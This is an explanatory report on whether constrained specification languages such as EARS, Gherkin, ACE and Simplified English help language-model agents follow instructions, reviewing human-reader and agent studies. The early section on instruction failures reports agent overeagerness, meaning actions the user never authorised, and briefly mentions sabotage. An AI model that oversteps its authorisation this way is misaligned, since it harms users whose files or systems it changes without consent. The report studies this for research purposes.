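# Do constrained specification languages make AI agents follow instructions more faithfully?

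## What is a constrained specification language, and how could one make an agent more faithful?

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model reads its instructions, takes a step, reads the result and takes another, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Its instructions include a system prompt, which whoever deploys the agent writes and which precedes every conversation, and a user's task request. Software teams often also keep a specification file that describes what the finished program must do. People write most of these texts in free prose, meaning ordinary language with no imposed grammar, vocabulary or template.

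A constrained specification language restricts how an author may write instructions for an agent. The restriction can be a limited grammar and vocabulary, a template with fixed slots, or a notation that resembles program code. Researchers and toolmakers who propose such languages hope they will make agents more faithful, meaning that an agent follows the instructions as the author meant them, completes all of them, and does nothing the author did not authorise.

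A constrained specification language restricts the text that goes into the model. Many developers also restrict the model's output, for instance by requiring every answer in JSON, a data format of named fields. That is a separate intervention with its own drawbacks. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that it sharply lowered some weaker models' scores on hard mathematics. Such drawbacks are not evidence against writing instructions in a template.

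### From headings to code

The lightest constraint is a set of headings. *SpecFirst* (2026), a study of specification files for coding agents, used Markdown documents with named sections and compared them with a stricter format called OpenSpec. An OpenSpec author marks each requirement as MUST, SHOULD or MAY and adds concrete scenarios.

Requirement templates constrain the structure of each sentence. The best known is EARS, which Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009) tried out on requirements for aircraft engine controllers in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*. According to *EARS*, the page of a 2018 workshop on the notation, the clauses always follow the same order: an optional precondition, an optional trigger, the name of the system, the word "shall" and the response. A keyword shows what kind of condition applies. "While" introduces a state, "When" an event, "Where" an optional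 feature of the product, and "If … then" something unwanted, such as a failed sensor. A requirement with no keyword holds at all times.

Gherkin describes behaviour through example scenarios. "Given" states the context, "When" the event and "Then" the expected outcome. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) call Gherkin semi-formal because its keywords are fixed but the text after them is ordinary language, a description that also fits EARS. They had language models translate Canadian food-safety rules into Gherkin. One result, paraphrased, reads: given dried whole egg, when the laboratory analyses it, then it contains no more than 5% water. In interviews for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), practitioners who used Gherkin mostly kept it for acceptance criteria and end-to-end tests. Five practitioners considered format secondary, while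 four thought structure was important for a reliable agent.

A controlled natural language (CNL) goes further and restricts the grammar and vocabulary of the whole text. Some CNLs are written for human readers and have rules such as "use only words from the approved dictionary". Others have a formal grammar, so a program can translate each sentence into logic.

The notations at the far end look like code. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called CNL-P, which divides a prompt into labelled blocks for the agent's persona, constraints, data types, variables, and a "worker" that lists the steps. Its published grammar still allows ambiguity, because it defines a description as any string of words, which can be as ambiguous inside a labelled block as outside one. The paper's claim that the grammar eliminates the ambiguity of natural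 language is therefore too strong.

### How an instruction fails

An agent can misinterpret an instruction by acting on a reading that the author did not intend. It can also understand an instruction but skip it, a common risk when a prompt contains many instructions. Or it can do more than the request authorised, often while also completing the task. This is called scope creep or, in recent papers, overeagerness.

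Definitions of scope creep differ. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat it as a problem of authorisation, distinct from a lack of ability. *SNARE* (2026) restates their formal definition, under which an action is overeager if the prompt did not authorise it and it either changes the file system or reads a file that the test scenario marks as sensitive. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead judge actions against what a reasonable user would expect. They distinguish overeagerness from sabotage, where the model works towards a goal other than the user's. An action can be overeager under one definition but not the other when the request doesn't address it, and most requests leave most things unspecified.

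Take an everyday one: "Clean up the old experiment files in the shared folder before the release."

Part of the trouble is that the words are ambiguous. "Old" may describe the files, meaning those nobody has edited recently, or it may describe the experiment, which would include a results table that a colleague edited yesterday. "Before the release" may set a deadline, or it may pick out the files that were in the folder before the release. "Clean up" can mean delete, archive, or sort into subfolders.

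The rest is underspecification, where the request leaves out something the agent needs to know. It doesn't specify how old a file must be to count as old, whether files that belong to other teams count, or what should happen to an old file that the release still depends on. Reading the sentence more closely won't answer these questions. The line between the two problems isn't always sharp. For example, uncertainty about whether to delete or archive a file could be attributed to a word with two senses or to a decision that nobody made.

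*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and sorts missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each problem lowers success. It used 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six damaged versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Over 20,160 runs with five models, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three categories. A language that only removes ambiguity would then be treating the smaller problem. The comparison is rough, though, because there is no common scale for judging whether a given ambiguity is as severe as a given omission.

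The results on constraints are directly relevant to scope creep. When the constraints were unclear or absent, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the intended restrictions fell by 73 points. In some of those runs the agent had never seen the restriction it broke, so the drop in compliance is less a measure of disobedience than of how often agents violate restrictions that nobody stated.

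An agent that noticed a gap in its instructions could ask about it, but *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggle to tell well-specified software tasks from underspecified ones. Models often guess instead, and many of their guesses are good. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost perfectly. However, large drops in performance after a model update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

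*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests testing a specification for ambiguity by giving it to two engineers or two independent models and checking whether the results behave alike. The test misses any gap that both fill in the same wrong way, such as when two agents both delete the old experiment files.

### The cleanup request in several notations

Putting the request into EARS without adding any detail gives something like "When the user asks, the agent shall clean up the old experiment files in the shared folder before the release." This sentence follows the template, but it still has every gap in the original request, and "old experiment files" can still be read two ways.

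Suppose the author now settles the open points. The files are those in one folder, the vision team owns them, and nobody has modified them for at least 180 days. The agent should archive them and delete nothing. Files that the release configuration names must stay, and so must files whose owner is unclear, which the agent should report. The release is on 12 March. In EARS:

> While release.yaml does not name a file in /shared/experiments, when the agent finds that the vision team owns the file and that nobody has modified it for at least 180 days, the agent shall move the file to /archive/experiments.
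>
> If the agent cannot tell who owns a file in /shared/experiments, then the agent shall leave the file in place and list it in the report.
>
> The agent shall leave every other file in place.
>
> The agent shall delete no file.
>
> The agent shall finish before 12 March.

In Gherkin:

```gherkin
Feature: Archive old experiment files

  Scenario: An old file that the release does not need
    Given a file in /shared/experiments that the vision team owns
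    And nobody has modified the file for at least 180 days
    And release.yaml does not name the file
    When the agent runs the cleanup
    Then the agent moves the file to /archive/experiments

  Scenario: A file with no clear owner
    Given a file in /shared/experiments whose owner the agent cannot tell
    When the agent runs the cleanup
    Then the file stays in place
    And the report lists the file

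  Scenario: Any other file
    Given a file that neither scenario above describes
    When the agent runs the cleanup
    Then the file stays in place

  Scenario: The run as a whole
    When the agent runs the cleanup
    Then the agent deletes no file
    And the agent finishes before 12 March
```

In a code-like form, loosely after the blocks of CNL-P:

```
CONSTRAINTS
  delete: never
  finish_before: 12 March
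  files_outside_source: leave in place

VARIABLES
  source = /shared/experiments
  target = /archive/experiments

WORKER archive_old_files
  FOR EACH file IN source
    IF owner(file) is unknown
      LEAVE file in place
      ADD file TO report
    ELSE IF owner(file) = vision_team
        AND days_since_change(file) >= 180
        AND release.yaml does not name file
      MOVE file TO target
    ELSE
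      LEAVE file in place
```

And in prose with the same facts:

> Before 12 March, please move our old experiment files to /archive/experiments. I mean files in /shared/experiments that the vision team owns, that nobody has modified for at least 180 days, and that aren't named in release.yaml. Leave every other file where it is, and don't delete anything. If you can't tell who owns a file in that folder, leave it there and list it in your report.

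The prose version is the shortest of the four, and a competent reader probably wouldn't misread it in any way that the others prevent. But the notations draw the author's attention to different details. Anyone who writes the code-like version has to choose a comparison sign, and so has to decide whether day 180 counts, while someone writing "for 180 days" in prose may never notice the question. Gherkin is awkward for the blanket rules because its scenarios are meant to be examples, and "any other file" isn't one. None of the four versions specifies whether files in subfolders count.

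### Four ways a constrained language could help

Most obviously, a constrained language helps the person writing the instructions, even before a model reads them. An empty slot for "prohibited behaviour" reminds the writer to decide whether the agent may delete things. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 developers who wrote Python programs with ChatGPT's help. A third prompted as they liked. Another third first filled in a light template with a goal, inputs, outputs, Given/When/Then criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last third had a fuller template that also required invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviours, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

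All the developers started from the same task description, so any extra facts had to come from them. Out of 33 hidden tests, the average program failed 21.5 with no template, 19.7 with the light one and 11.4 with the full one. The light template, which gave developers a structure with Given/When/Then lines, reduced failures by only 8.7%, while the full template, which made them answer particular questions, reduced failures by 47.2%. The larger reduction calls for caution because the hidden tests fell into classes, such as invariant violations and edge cases, that the full template asked about. In the adjusted analysis, the difference between the full template and none was also no longer statistically significant after Onagh and Nayebi corrected for multiple comparisons.

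A constrained language could also make sentences less ambiguous. EARS puts the trigger in a fixed place, so it is clear which clause it belongs to. A CNL with a formal grammar can assign each sentence exactly one meaning, but that guarantee applies only to the program that parses the sentence. A language model doesn't run that parser and may still interpret "old experiment files" differently than the parser does. The potential gain depends on how often current models misread careful prose.

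Layout may also help. A model that has to follow forty instructions may miss fewer of them when each is on its own line under a label than when they run together in paragraphs. Early evidence is mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how accurately models recalled identical content presented as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table. No format won consistently, and prose was best or tied for best in three of the five settings where the formats clearly differed. The test measured recall, so the results may not apply to following instructions.

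The remaining route relies on ordinary programs, which can process instructions that follow a grammar, rather than on the model's understanding. A linter, a program that checks a text against rules of form and consistency, can flag a variable that the author never defined. Other programs can check what the agent did. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a specification that forbids changes to a payment system's ledger module, a rule that an automated check can enforce on every change the agent submits. For the cleanup, a script could compare the list of moved files with the conditions and stop the run at the first mismatch. Somebody could write that script from the prose version too, so the constrained versions would mainly make it easier to write, or possible to generate.

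### Separating the form from the facts

Most demonstrations of structured prompting set a short, casual request against a long, structured one. The structured prompt usually wins, and nobody can say whether the structure or the added facts did the work. Separating them takes four versions of each request:

| | Prose | Constrained form |
|---|---|---|
| Bare content | A: the original cleanup request | B: the one-sentence EARS version |
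| Complete content | C: the prose paragraph with all the facts | D: the EARS rules, the Gherkin scenarios or the code-like version |

Let each letter stand for the share of runs in which the agent does what the author intended. The usual demonstration reports D − A, which is the sum of two quantities:

D − A = (C − A) + (D − C)

The first bracket is the effect of the facts, and the second is the effect of the form. B − A is the effect of the form when the facts are still missing. It could be negative if a crisp "shall" makes an agent less likely to stop and ask about them.

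All four versions need scoring against the same intention. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) did not do this when it compared one-sentence requests with specifications that filled eight slots (what, why, who, when and so on). A language model acting as judge scored the specifications against their full text, but for the short requests it had to guess what the user wanted. In English, the short requests scored higher on fit to the user's intent, 4.49 to 4.23 out of 5, probably because a guess is easy to satisfy. A second comparison in the same study is more informative because it held the content fixed. The same specification scored 2.45 as raw JSON and 4.23 as text under headings. So form can matter a good deal, at least when one of the forms is bad.

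Comparisons of C with D are becoming more common. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding agents one software design in five formats, from flowing prose to formal notation, with the same components and constraints in each. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, controlled the wording more tightly. Two models turned short psychological theories into equations, receiving the same statements either as connected prose or as lines labelled HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. If labels rule out alternative interpretations, the two models should have built more similar programs from the labelled version. They did not by Panossian's preregistered criteria, although one measure moved in the predicted direction. The study measured agreement between models in single calls, which is quite different from testing an agent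 that can act freely in a shared folder.

The four-way design also cannot measure how a template affects what authors write, because the experimenter writes all the texts. That effect may be the template's largest benefit. Measuring it requires giving authors a goal and a notation, then checking which facts they include. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment comes close, but it lacks a group of developers who received the full list of questions and answered them in ordinary paragraphs. Without that group, the improvement could have come from the template or from a good checklist.

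## What have controlled languages done for human readers and for parsers?

Controlled languages are decades older than language models. Some were designed for people, mainly those who have to carry out technical procedures in a second language. Others were designed for programs and needed every sentence to have only one reading, but rules that work for a program can mislead human readers.

### One word, one meaning

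The best-known controlled language for human readers is ASD Simplified Technical English, which aircraft manufacturers use for maintenance manuals. Older studies call it AECMA Simplified English, or just Simplified English. It sets a standard vocabulary and rules for syntax and sentence length. Macmillan's *Understanding Simplified English for Nonnative Speakers*, a textbook page, puts the vocabulary of such languages at about 1,000 words with one meaning each. "Right", for example, is the opposite of "left" and never means "correct". In ordinary English, "turn the valve to the right position" could mean the correct position or the one on the right, and an author who follows the rule has to choose between them.

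The International Civil Aviation Organization argued in 1996 that the dominance of English in maintenance documents made a strong case for simplifying it (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). Manufacturers had adopted a controlled form of English before anyone had much evidence that it worked. *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension* (Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson, 2016) describes the complaints at the time, including one critic's request in 1988 to see the research behind the rules. Several groups ran experiments in the 1990s to provide that evidence.

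### Who understood Simplified English better

*Issues in Conducting Empirical Evaluations of Controlled Languages* (Holmback, Shubert and Spyridakis, 1996) describes one of the early tests, sponsored by Boeing, in which 130 engineering students each read one of four documents. The documents were two real maintenance procedures, A and B, each in a version from before Boeing adopted Simplified English in 1990 and a version from after. The students had 30 minutes to read their document and answer 20 questions, and they had to say where in the document they found each answer.

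Students who read procedure A in Simplified English understood and located significantly more of its content. Non-native speakers gained the most. The researchers found no significant effect for procedure B, and Simplified English did not save time on either procedure. They went back to the documents, saw that A was harder, and concluded that Simplified English helps with difficult texts.

An after-the-fact explanation from one pair of documents is weak evidence by itself, but Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996), in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, varied difficulty on purpose. They tested how well 175 working aircraft technicians understood workcards, the task sheets that mechanics work from. The 16 cards differed in difficulty, language and page layout. Simplified English improved comprehension, particularly on the difficult cards and for non-native speakers. Layout made no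 difference.

These experiments come closer than most prompt comparisons to keeping the facts fixed and changing only the form. In the Boeing study, both versions of each procedure had the same or almost the same content. But the questions concentrated on passages where the versions differed, so the gain across a whole manual is probably smaller. The older versions were also ordinary company writing. Holmback and colleagues point out that they did not compare Simplified English with the best technical writing, the comparison an author would need to choose between a controlled language and careful prose.

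Later results were weaker. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors at Mexican aviation schools. Comprehension rose somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart, 1998) found no significant overall difference among 41 technical students from 21 countries, though the weaker readers seemed to benefit more. With only 41 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Eckert's result is harder to dismiss because all the participants were non-native speakers, the group that had gained most in the earlier tests.

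Jahchan and colleagues reviewed five 1990s experiments on Simplified English. Two found a significant general advantage for it, three did not, and none found that people worked significantly faster with it. In all five, the researchers concluded that it did not harm comprehension where it failed to help.

Most of these studies tested readers with questions about a text, but a mechanic has to carry out the instructions. *Effects of job instruction on maintenance task performance* (2002) tested experienced and inexperienced people on an easy and a difficult task on a small engine. They made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original instructions, and more errors with a hybrid of the two. The benefit did not depend on difficulty or expertise, which disagrees with the comprehension tests. The result is not settled, because one of the three null findings in the 2016 review came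 from a thesis by Chervak on the performance of a maintenance procedure. Still, the hybrid's poor results are a reason to worry about adding a few controlled sentences to an existing prompt and leaving the rest unchanged.

Readers with limited English may benefit more from a translation than from simplified English. *Language error in aviation maintenance data from Asia* (2005) tested several aids, including Simplified English, with 254 maintenance staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries. Only a Chinese translation made a significant difference, and staff who had it worked about 10% faster.

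Cutting words can also make a message harder to understand. Jahchan and colleagues recount a 1976 experiment in which pilots listened to synthesised cockpit warnings. Some were bare keywords, such as "fuel low", and others put the same keywords in a sentence, such as "The fuel pressure is low". The pilots responded about a second sooner to the sentences, even though the sentences took longer to play. The extra words ruled out other interpretations and gave the pilots more time to take in the important ones. The warnings were spoken, so the result may not hold for written text, but it is a reason to doubt that a clipped, code-like instruction is easier to understand just because it is shorter.

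### How Attempto Controlled English picks one reading

Attempto Controlled English (ACE) looks like ordinary English, but a parser, a program that analyses grammar, can translate every sentence it accepts into logic. According to Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, each ACE sentence has only one meaning, even if it would be ambiguous in full English.

In ordinary English, "Every customer enters a card with a code" could mean that the card has a code on it or that the customer uses a code to enter the card. It could also mean that each customer has their own card or that they all enter the same one. ACE has rules that resolve both ambiguities.

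1. **Attachment.** A prepositional phrase modifies the verb and never the noun. "With a code" therefore goes with "enters", and the customer uses the code to enter the card.
2. **Scope.** A word such as "every" or "a" takes effect where it stands and covers the rest of the sentence. "Every customer" comes before "a card" and "a code", so each customer may have a different card and a different code.
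3. **Translation.** In simplified notation, the result is:

∀x (customer(x) → ∃y ∃z (card(y) ∧ code(z) ∧ enters_with(x, y, z)))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". In words, for every x, if x is a customer, then there is a card y and a code z such that x enters y with z.

An author who meant that the code belongs to the card has to write "Every customer enters a card that has a code", because a relative clause modifies the noun immediately before it. If all the customers enter one and the same card, the author can write "There is a card that every customer enters." That moves "there is" to the front of the formula:

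∃y (card(y) ∧ ∀x (customer(x) → enters(x, y)))

The rules may select a reading that the writer didn't intend, or even one that most people wouldn't choose. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) gives both English paraphrases of "A customer enters a card with a code" and confirms that ACE keeps only the one in which the customer uses the code. Many English speakers would probably assume that the card has the code. Similarly, "A cat is an animal" in ACE means that there is at least one cat that is an animal, so a writer who wants to talk about cats in general has to write "every cat".

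References to earlier nouns are riskier in an instruction. If a text introduces a blue ball and then a red ball, "the ball" means the red one under Attempto's rules, because it was mentioned last. By the same rule, "There is an old folder. There is a new folder. The agent empties the folder" means that the agent empties the new folder. A human colleague would probably ask which folder the author meant, but the parser applies its rule without asking.

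The 1996 paper *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* explains that ACE excludes some ambiguous sentences, but that excluding all of them would make the language very unnatural. Kuhn's 2014 survey of controlled languages later rated such languages on precision and naturalness, among other scales. For the ambiguous sentences that remain, ACE's parser picks a reading by rule and shows the writer a paraphrase with brackets around the words that belong together. If that isn't what the writer meant, they have to reword the sentence.

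ACE's rules ensure that the parser interprets a sentence the same way every time, but that interpretation may not be what the writer meant. The writer has to catch such errors by reading the paraphrase.

### The EARS templates and their first trial

EARS requires much less of the people who write in it, and it has no parser that assigns meanings. Mavin and colleagues defined five types of requirement in their 2009 study. The examples below are adapted from that study.

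| Type | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous (always active) | The *system* shall *response* | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed. |
| Event-driven | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response* | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on. |
| State-driven | While *state*, the *system* shall *response* | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set rate. |
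| Optional feature | Where *feature is included*, the *system* shall *response* | Where the control system includes overspeed protection, it shall test that function before dispatch. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *response* | If the airspeed reading is faulty, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed. |

Writers can combine the keywords, for example when the same event calls for different responses. A command for reverse thrust is normal on the ground but potentially catastrophic in the air. One requirement therefore begins "While the aircraft is on the ground, when …" and has the controller enable the thrust reverser, and the other begins "While the aircraft is in flight, if …" and has the controller block it. Unwanted behaviour has its own template because, in the engineers' experience, early requirements often left it out.

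The trial took place at Rolls-Royce, where a group of engineers, including the company's certification expert, worked through the part of the European engine regulations that deals most directly with control systems. They separated the requirements from guidance and background, then rewrote each requirement in a template. Because they split up compound requirements, the number of requirements rose from 36 to 47, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The total length fell by only about 9%.

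Mavin and colleagues also counted eight kinds of problem before and after the rewrite. Complexity, omission, duplication, untestable requirements and premature design decisions disappeared. Ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness declined but remained. They advise caution about the omission result because they had no evidence that they had found every missing requirement.

That pilot is promising, but it gives little evidence about the effect of the templates alone. The team tested the rules on the same text it had used to develop them, and judged the results itself. Nobody checked whether other engineers understood the new requirements better or built a better controller from them. The team also consulted safety and airworthiness specialists, and occasionally official advisory material, to work out what the regulation meant. Some of the improvement must come from the information and expert thought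 that went into the rewriting, and no comparison group rewrote the same text in good prose with the same help.

The published examples show that a template can fail to prevent problems in a requirement. One clause in the regulation concerned changes of control mode that result from a fault or failure. The EARS version begins "When the Engine Control System changes operational mode", so it covers mode changes from any cause. The engineers may have wanted the broader rule, but if they broadened it by accident, nothing in the template would have helped them notice. Another rewritten requirement forbids "unacceptable thrust or power oscillations" without saying which oscillations are unacceptable. The example for optional features departs from the template by naming the frequency of inspections and maintenance before "shall" instead of the system.

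### Writing the language correctly

Writers also find it difficult to follow the rules, even when doing so is part of their job. At Boeing, according to Holmback and colleagues, engineers who were not necessarily trained writers produced the maintenance procedures, using a checking program to help them conform to Simplified English. The researchers still could not say how well the documents complied, because no compliance standard existed and experts disagreed about what was acceptable. They tested the procedures as Boeing's writers had produced them, which makes the results more realistic, but nobody knows how much a strictly correct text would have helped.

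ACE is stricter, and its parser rejects sentences that most people would consider harmless. For example, it rejects "Every customer has a card. It is correct." because the first sentence may involve many cards, and Attempto's rules don't allow "it" to refer back to one of them. The accepted version is "Every customer has a card that is correct." Writers also have to hyphenate some verbs, as in "looks-up", so that the parser doesn't interpret "up" as a direction.

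Unlike a rejected sentence, an accepted sentence with the wrong meaning gives the author no warning, and this mistake is easy to make when writing prohibitions. In ACE, "it is false that" covers only the clause that follows it, so "It is false that the agent deletes a file and the agent moves a file" denies the deletion and asserts the move. Repeating "that" before the second clause extends the denial to both, but the sentence then rules out only the combination, and the agent could still do either one alone. To rule out both actions, the author needs two separate denials. Logicians will expect this, but other authors have to read the paraphrase closely to catch the error.

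Simplifying text for human readers can also change its content. Jahchan and colleagues discuss a Plain English Campaign example that replaces a heavy sentence about high-quality learning environments with "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." The new version is much easier to read, but it narrows learning environments to schools and learners to children, and it drops the idea that learning is a continuing process.

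### What carries over to a language model

A language model interprets an ACE sentence in a prompt as English, because it doesn't run ACE's parser. Its training on ordinary text may favour the interpretation in which the card has a code on it. An author who relies on the ACE reading could then be worse off than one who wrote prose, because they have stopped worrying about a sentence that is still ambiguous to the model.

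The rewrites are more useful to a prompt author than the default rules. "A card that has a code" and "There is a card that every customer enters" are also clear in ordinary English, so they should help even a model that was not trained on ACE. A prompt author can use such wording without adopting the language.

Earlier studies cited in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) give direct evidence that language models make mistakes with this kind of meaning. When translating English into logic, the models chose the wrong scope, dropped negations or added clauses that were not in the source. Part of the difficulty is that the English can be ambiguous. One audit cited in the paper found that up to 48% of the sentences in collections for this task had more than one legitimate reading.

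Like ACE, their remedy relies on a fixed grammar outside the model. A program derives the possible readings of a sentence, and a logic solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. When the program cannot complete the check, it abstains. Its verdicts were almost always correct. Models repaired only 4.8% of their own rejected formulas without the checker's help, 22.8% with its feedback, and 62.6% when it also showed them the closest valid reading.

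Unlike ACE, the checker in *FOL-Proof* accepts any legitimate reading of an ambiguous sentence. It could therefore approve a formula in which all the students read the same book when the writer meant that each student read some book. To prevent this, the writer has to choose between the readings at some point, as writers do in ACE when they check its paraphrase.

The findings on Simplified English are harder to apply to AI agents. Much of its benefit went to people with limited English, and current language models already have a large English vocabulary. The gains on difficult procedures may be more relevant, because a model could also have trouble with long, tangled instructions, though possibly for different reasons. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that maintenance staff typically detect language errors before they make a mistake on the aircraft. Agents often lack this safeguard.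 An agent that guesses instead of asking may act on its misreading at once, which would make clear wording more important for it than for a mechanic.

We also can't learn much about scope creep from the comprehension tests. They measured whether readers understood a workcard, and a mechanic who answers every question correctly may still replace a part that the card never mentioned.

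## What has behaviour-driven development shown about structured examples?

Behaviour-driven development (BDD) puts few limits on how people word a sentence. Teams discuss concrete examples of what the software should do, write them as Given/When/Then scenarios, and link the scenarios to code that tests the program. Software teams have worked this way for about twenty years, and their experience gives some idea of how well examples help people build what someone else has in mind.

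### From test names to scenarios

BDD began as a teaching aid. The programmer Dan North coached teams in test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code it tests, and he often met people who didn't know what to test or what to call their tests. *Introducing BDD* (2006) describes the remedies he collected. One was a colleague's utility that printed test names as plain sentences. Programmers then started choosing names that made sense to business users. North also liked to begin each name with "should", because it prompts readers to ask whether the program really should do that. He thought the more formal "shall", which EARS uses, was less open to challenge.

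In late 2004, North and the business analyst Chris Matts applied the idea to requirements. They wanted a template that analysts would find natural but that a program could break into parts and run. In one scenario from their cash machine example, the account is in credit, the card is valid and the machine contains cash, so the customer gets the money and the card back. In another, the account is overdrawn past its limit, and the outcomes include "ensure cash is not dispensed". So BDD has had prohibitions since the beginning, though this one covers only one outcome in one situation.

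In *Effective Behavior Driven Development*, Rose (2026) divides the current practice into discovery, formulation and automation. Discovery is a meeting where the team uses examples to find out what a feature has to do. Many teams call it the "three amigos" meeting, after the business representative, the developer and the tester who attend. Formulation turns the examples into scenarios that business people can read and review, and automation turns the scenarios into tests. Rose warns that discovery fails if the product owner has no time for the team, and that formulation fails if nobody from the business reviews the scenarios.

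### How a sentence runs code

To run a Gherkin scenario, a programmer has to write a step definition for each kind of line in it. A step definition is code that a tool such as Cucumber runs when it reaches a line of that kind. *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (de Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon, 2026) uses a worked example from Cucumber's documentation, and the scenario below is adapted from that example.

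```gherkin
Scenario: Alice has enough money
  Given Alice has 234.56 in the account
  When Alice tries to withdraw 200.00
  Then the withdrawal is successful
```

In JavaScript, the step definitions could look like this:

```js
Given('{word} has {float} in the account', function (name, balance) {
  this.accounts = { [name]: new Account(balance) };
});

When('{word} tries to withdraw {float}', function (name, amount) {
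  this.result = this.accounts[name].withdraw(amount);
});

Then('the withdrawal is successful', function () {
  assert.equal(this.result, 'successful');
});
```

Cucumber finds the pattern that matches the text after "Given", extracts "Alice" and 234.56, and runs the pattern's function, which creates an account. The function for the "When" line calls the bank's real code and stores the result. If the result isn't "successful", the function for the "Then" line raises an error and the scenario fails.

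The tool matches the sentence's text but does not interpret its meaning. According to Reqnroll's *Gherkin Reference*, the manual for a similar tool, the search for a step definition ignores keywords such as "Given" and "Then". "Given there is money in my account" and "Then there is money in my account" therefore count as the same step, although the first should put money in the account and the second should check that it is there. The manual recommends rewording them, which also makes them more precise. Reqnroll also ignores any free text under the feature's title when it runs the tests. A line there saying "the agent must never delete anything" would inform a human reader or a language model, but no test would enforce it.

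Nothing guarantees that the code behind a step matches the step's wording. In Cucumber's documentation, the sample step definition for "I have 42 cucumbers in my belly" compares the 42 with a response status. The sample only illustrates the syntax, but Cucumber would run it like any other step definition. Any precision a scenario has as a test comes from its step definitions, and a language model that receives only the feature file doesn't have them.

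### Behaviour or clicks

The cleanup request from the start of this report can become an imperative scenario, which lists the steps to take:

```gherkin
When the agent opens /shared/experiments
And the agent sorts the files by date
And the agent selects the files that nobody has modified for 180 days
And the agent moves the selected files to /archive/experiments
```

A declarative scenario states the behaviour that the author wants:

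```gherkin
When the agent runs the cleanup
Then the shared folder contains no old experiment files
```

Practitioners mostly recommend the declarative style. Automation Panda's *BDD 101 Writing Good Gherkin* (2017) calls step-by-step procedures beginners' biggest mistake, because one long procedure tends to cover several behaviours and it takes longer to find out why it failed. Procedures also break when somebody redesigns the screen, even if the program still works correctly. Reqnroll's manual tells writers to imagine it is 1922, when there were no computers, and to leave technical details to the step definitions.

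But a declarative step such as "I submit the form with correct data" can leave it unclear what happens, as Alister Scott pointed out when he compared both styles on a web form in a guest post for the browser-testing tool Watir. A human team can look up "correct data" in the step definition, but an agent that has only the scenario has to guess what it means.

The declarative version above is also dangerous with an agent that acts on real files, because deleting the old files would satisfy it just as well as archiving them. The imperative version names the action, although it doesn't rule out others. An author could keep the declarative style and specify the outcome more exactly by writing "the archive contains every old experiment file, unchanged". The usual advice depends on somebody else having already decided which methods are acceptable, which may not be true with an agent.

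### What teams report

Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou (2018), in *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*, surveyed 75 practitioners in 26 countries. They recruited mainly through BDD discussion groups and by writing to contributors to BDD projects, so the sample probably leans towards people who like the method. Respondents could choose several benefits and several challenges from a list.

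| Benefit | Share | Challenge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications use terms from the users' field | 67% | It changes how the team works | 51% |
| Better communication between stakeholders | 61% | The benefits are hard to quantify | 35% |
| The team can run the specification to check the program | 52% | It is hard to learn | 28% |
| Maintainers can see what the code is for | 50% | It can lower productivity | 20% |

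Maintenance was a common complaint. When several scenarios repeat the same material, a change to one requires changes to others, and 61% of respondents thought this duplication could make a specification hard to extend or change. Forty per cent dealt with duplicates by hand, and 17% had given up trying to deal with them. One team abandoned BDD because the code underneath the scenarios became less and less readable, even though the scenarios themselves stayed readable.

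*Perception of Professionals Regarding Behavior-Driven Development (BDD)* (Ribeiro dos Santos, Melo and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 43 professionals, had similar results. Respondents most often named communication as the main benefit, and lack of experience and the writing itself as the main difficulties. Everyone gave BDD at least 5 out of 10 for the quality of what they delivered, but ratings for faster delivery ranged from 0 to 10. The correlations between experience and the various ratings were between 0.07 and 0.24, and with 43 people even the largest could easily be chance, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that inexperience directly harms the work.

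These are opinions, and people may overrate a method they have invested in. Wang and Wagner (2018), in *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development*, ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment. They gave 44 students 30 descriptions of unsafe behaviour in small robot vehicles, such as a car that doesn't stop for an obstacle while parking itself. Half the students wrote Given/When/Then scenarios and turned them into automated tests. The others wrote acceptance criteria in plain text and tested by hand. Each student then spent 15 minutes explaining their tests to another student, who played a business analyst, and 15 minutes playing the analyst.

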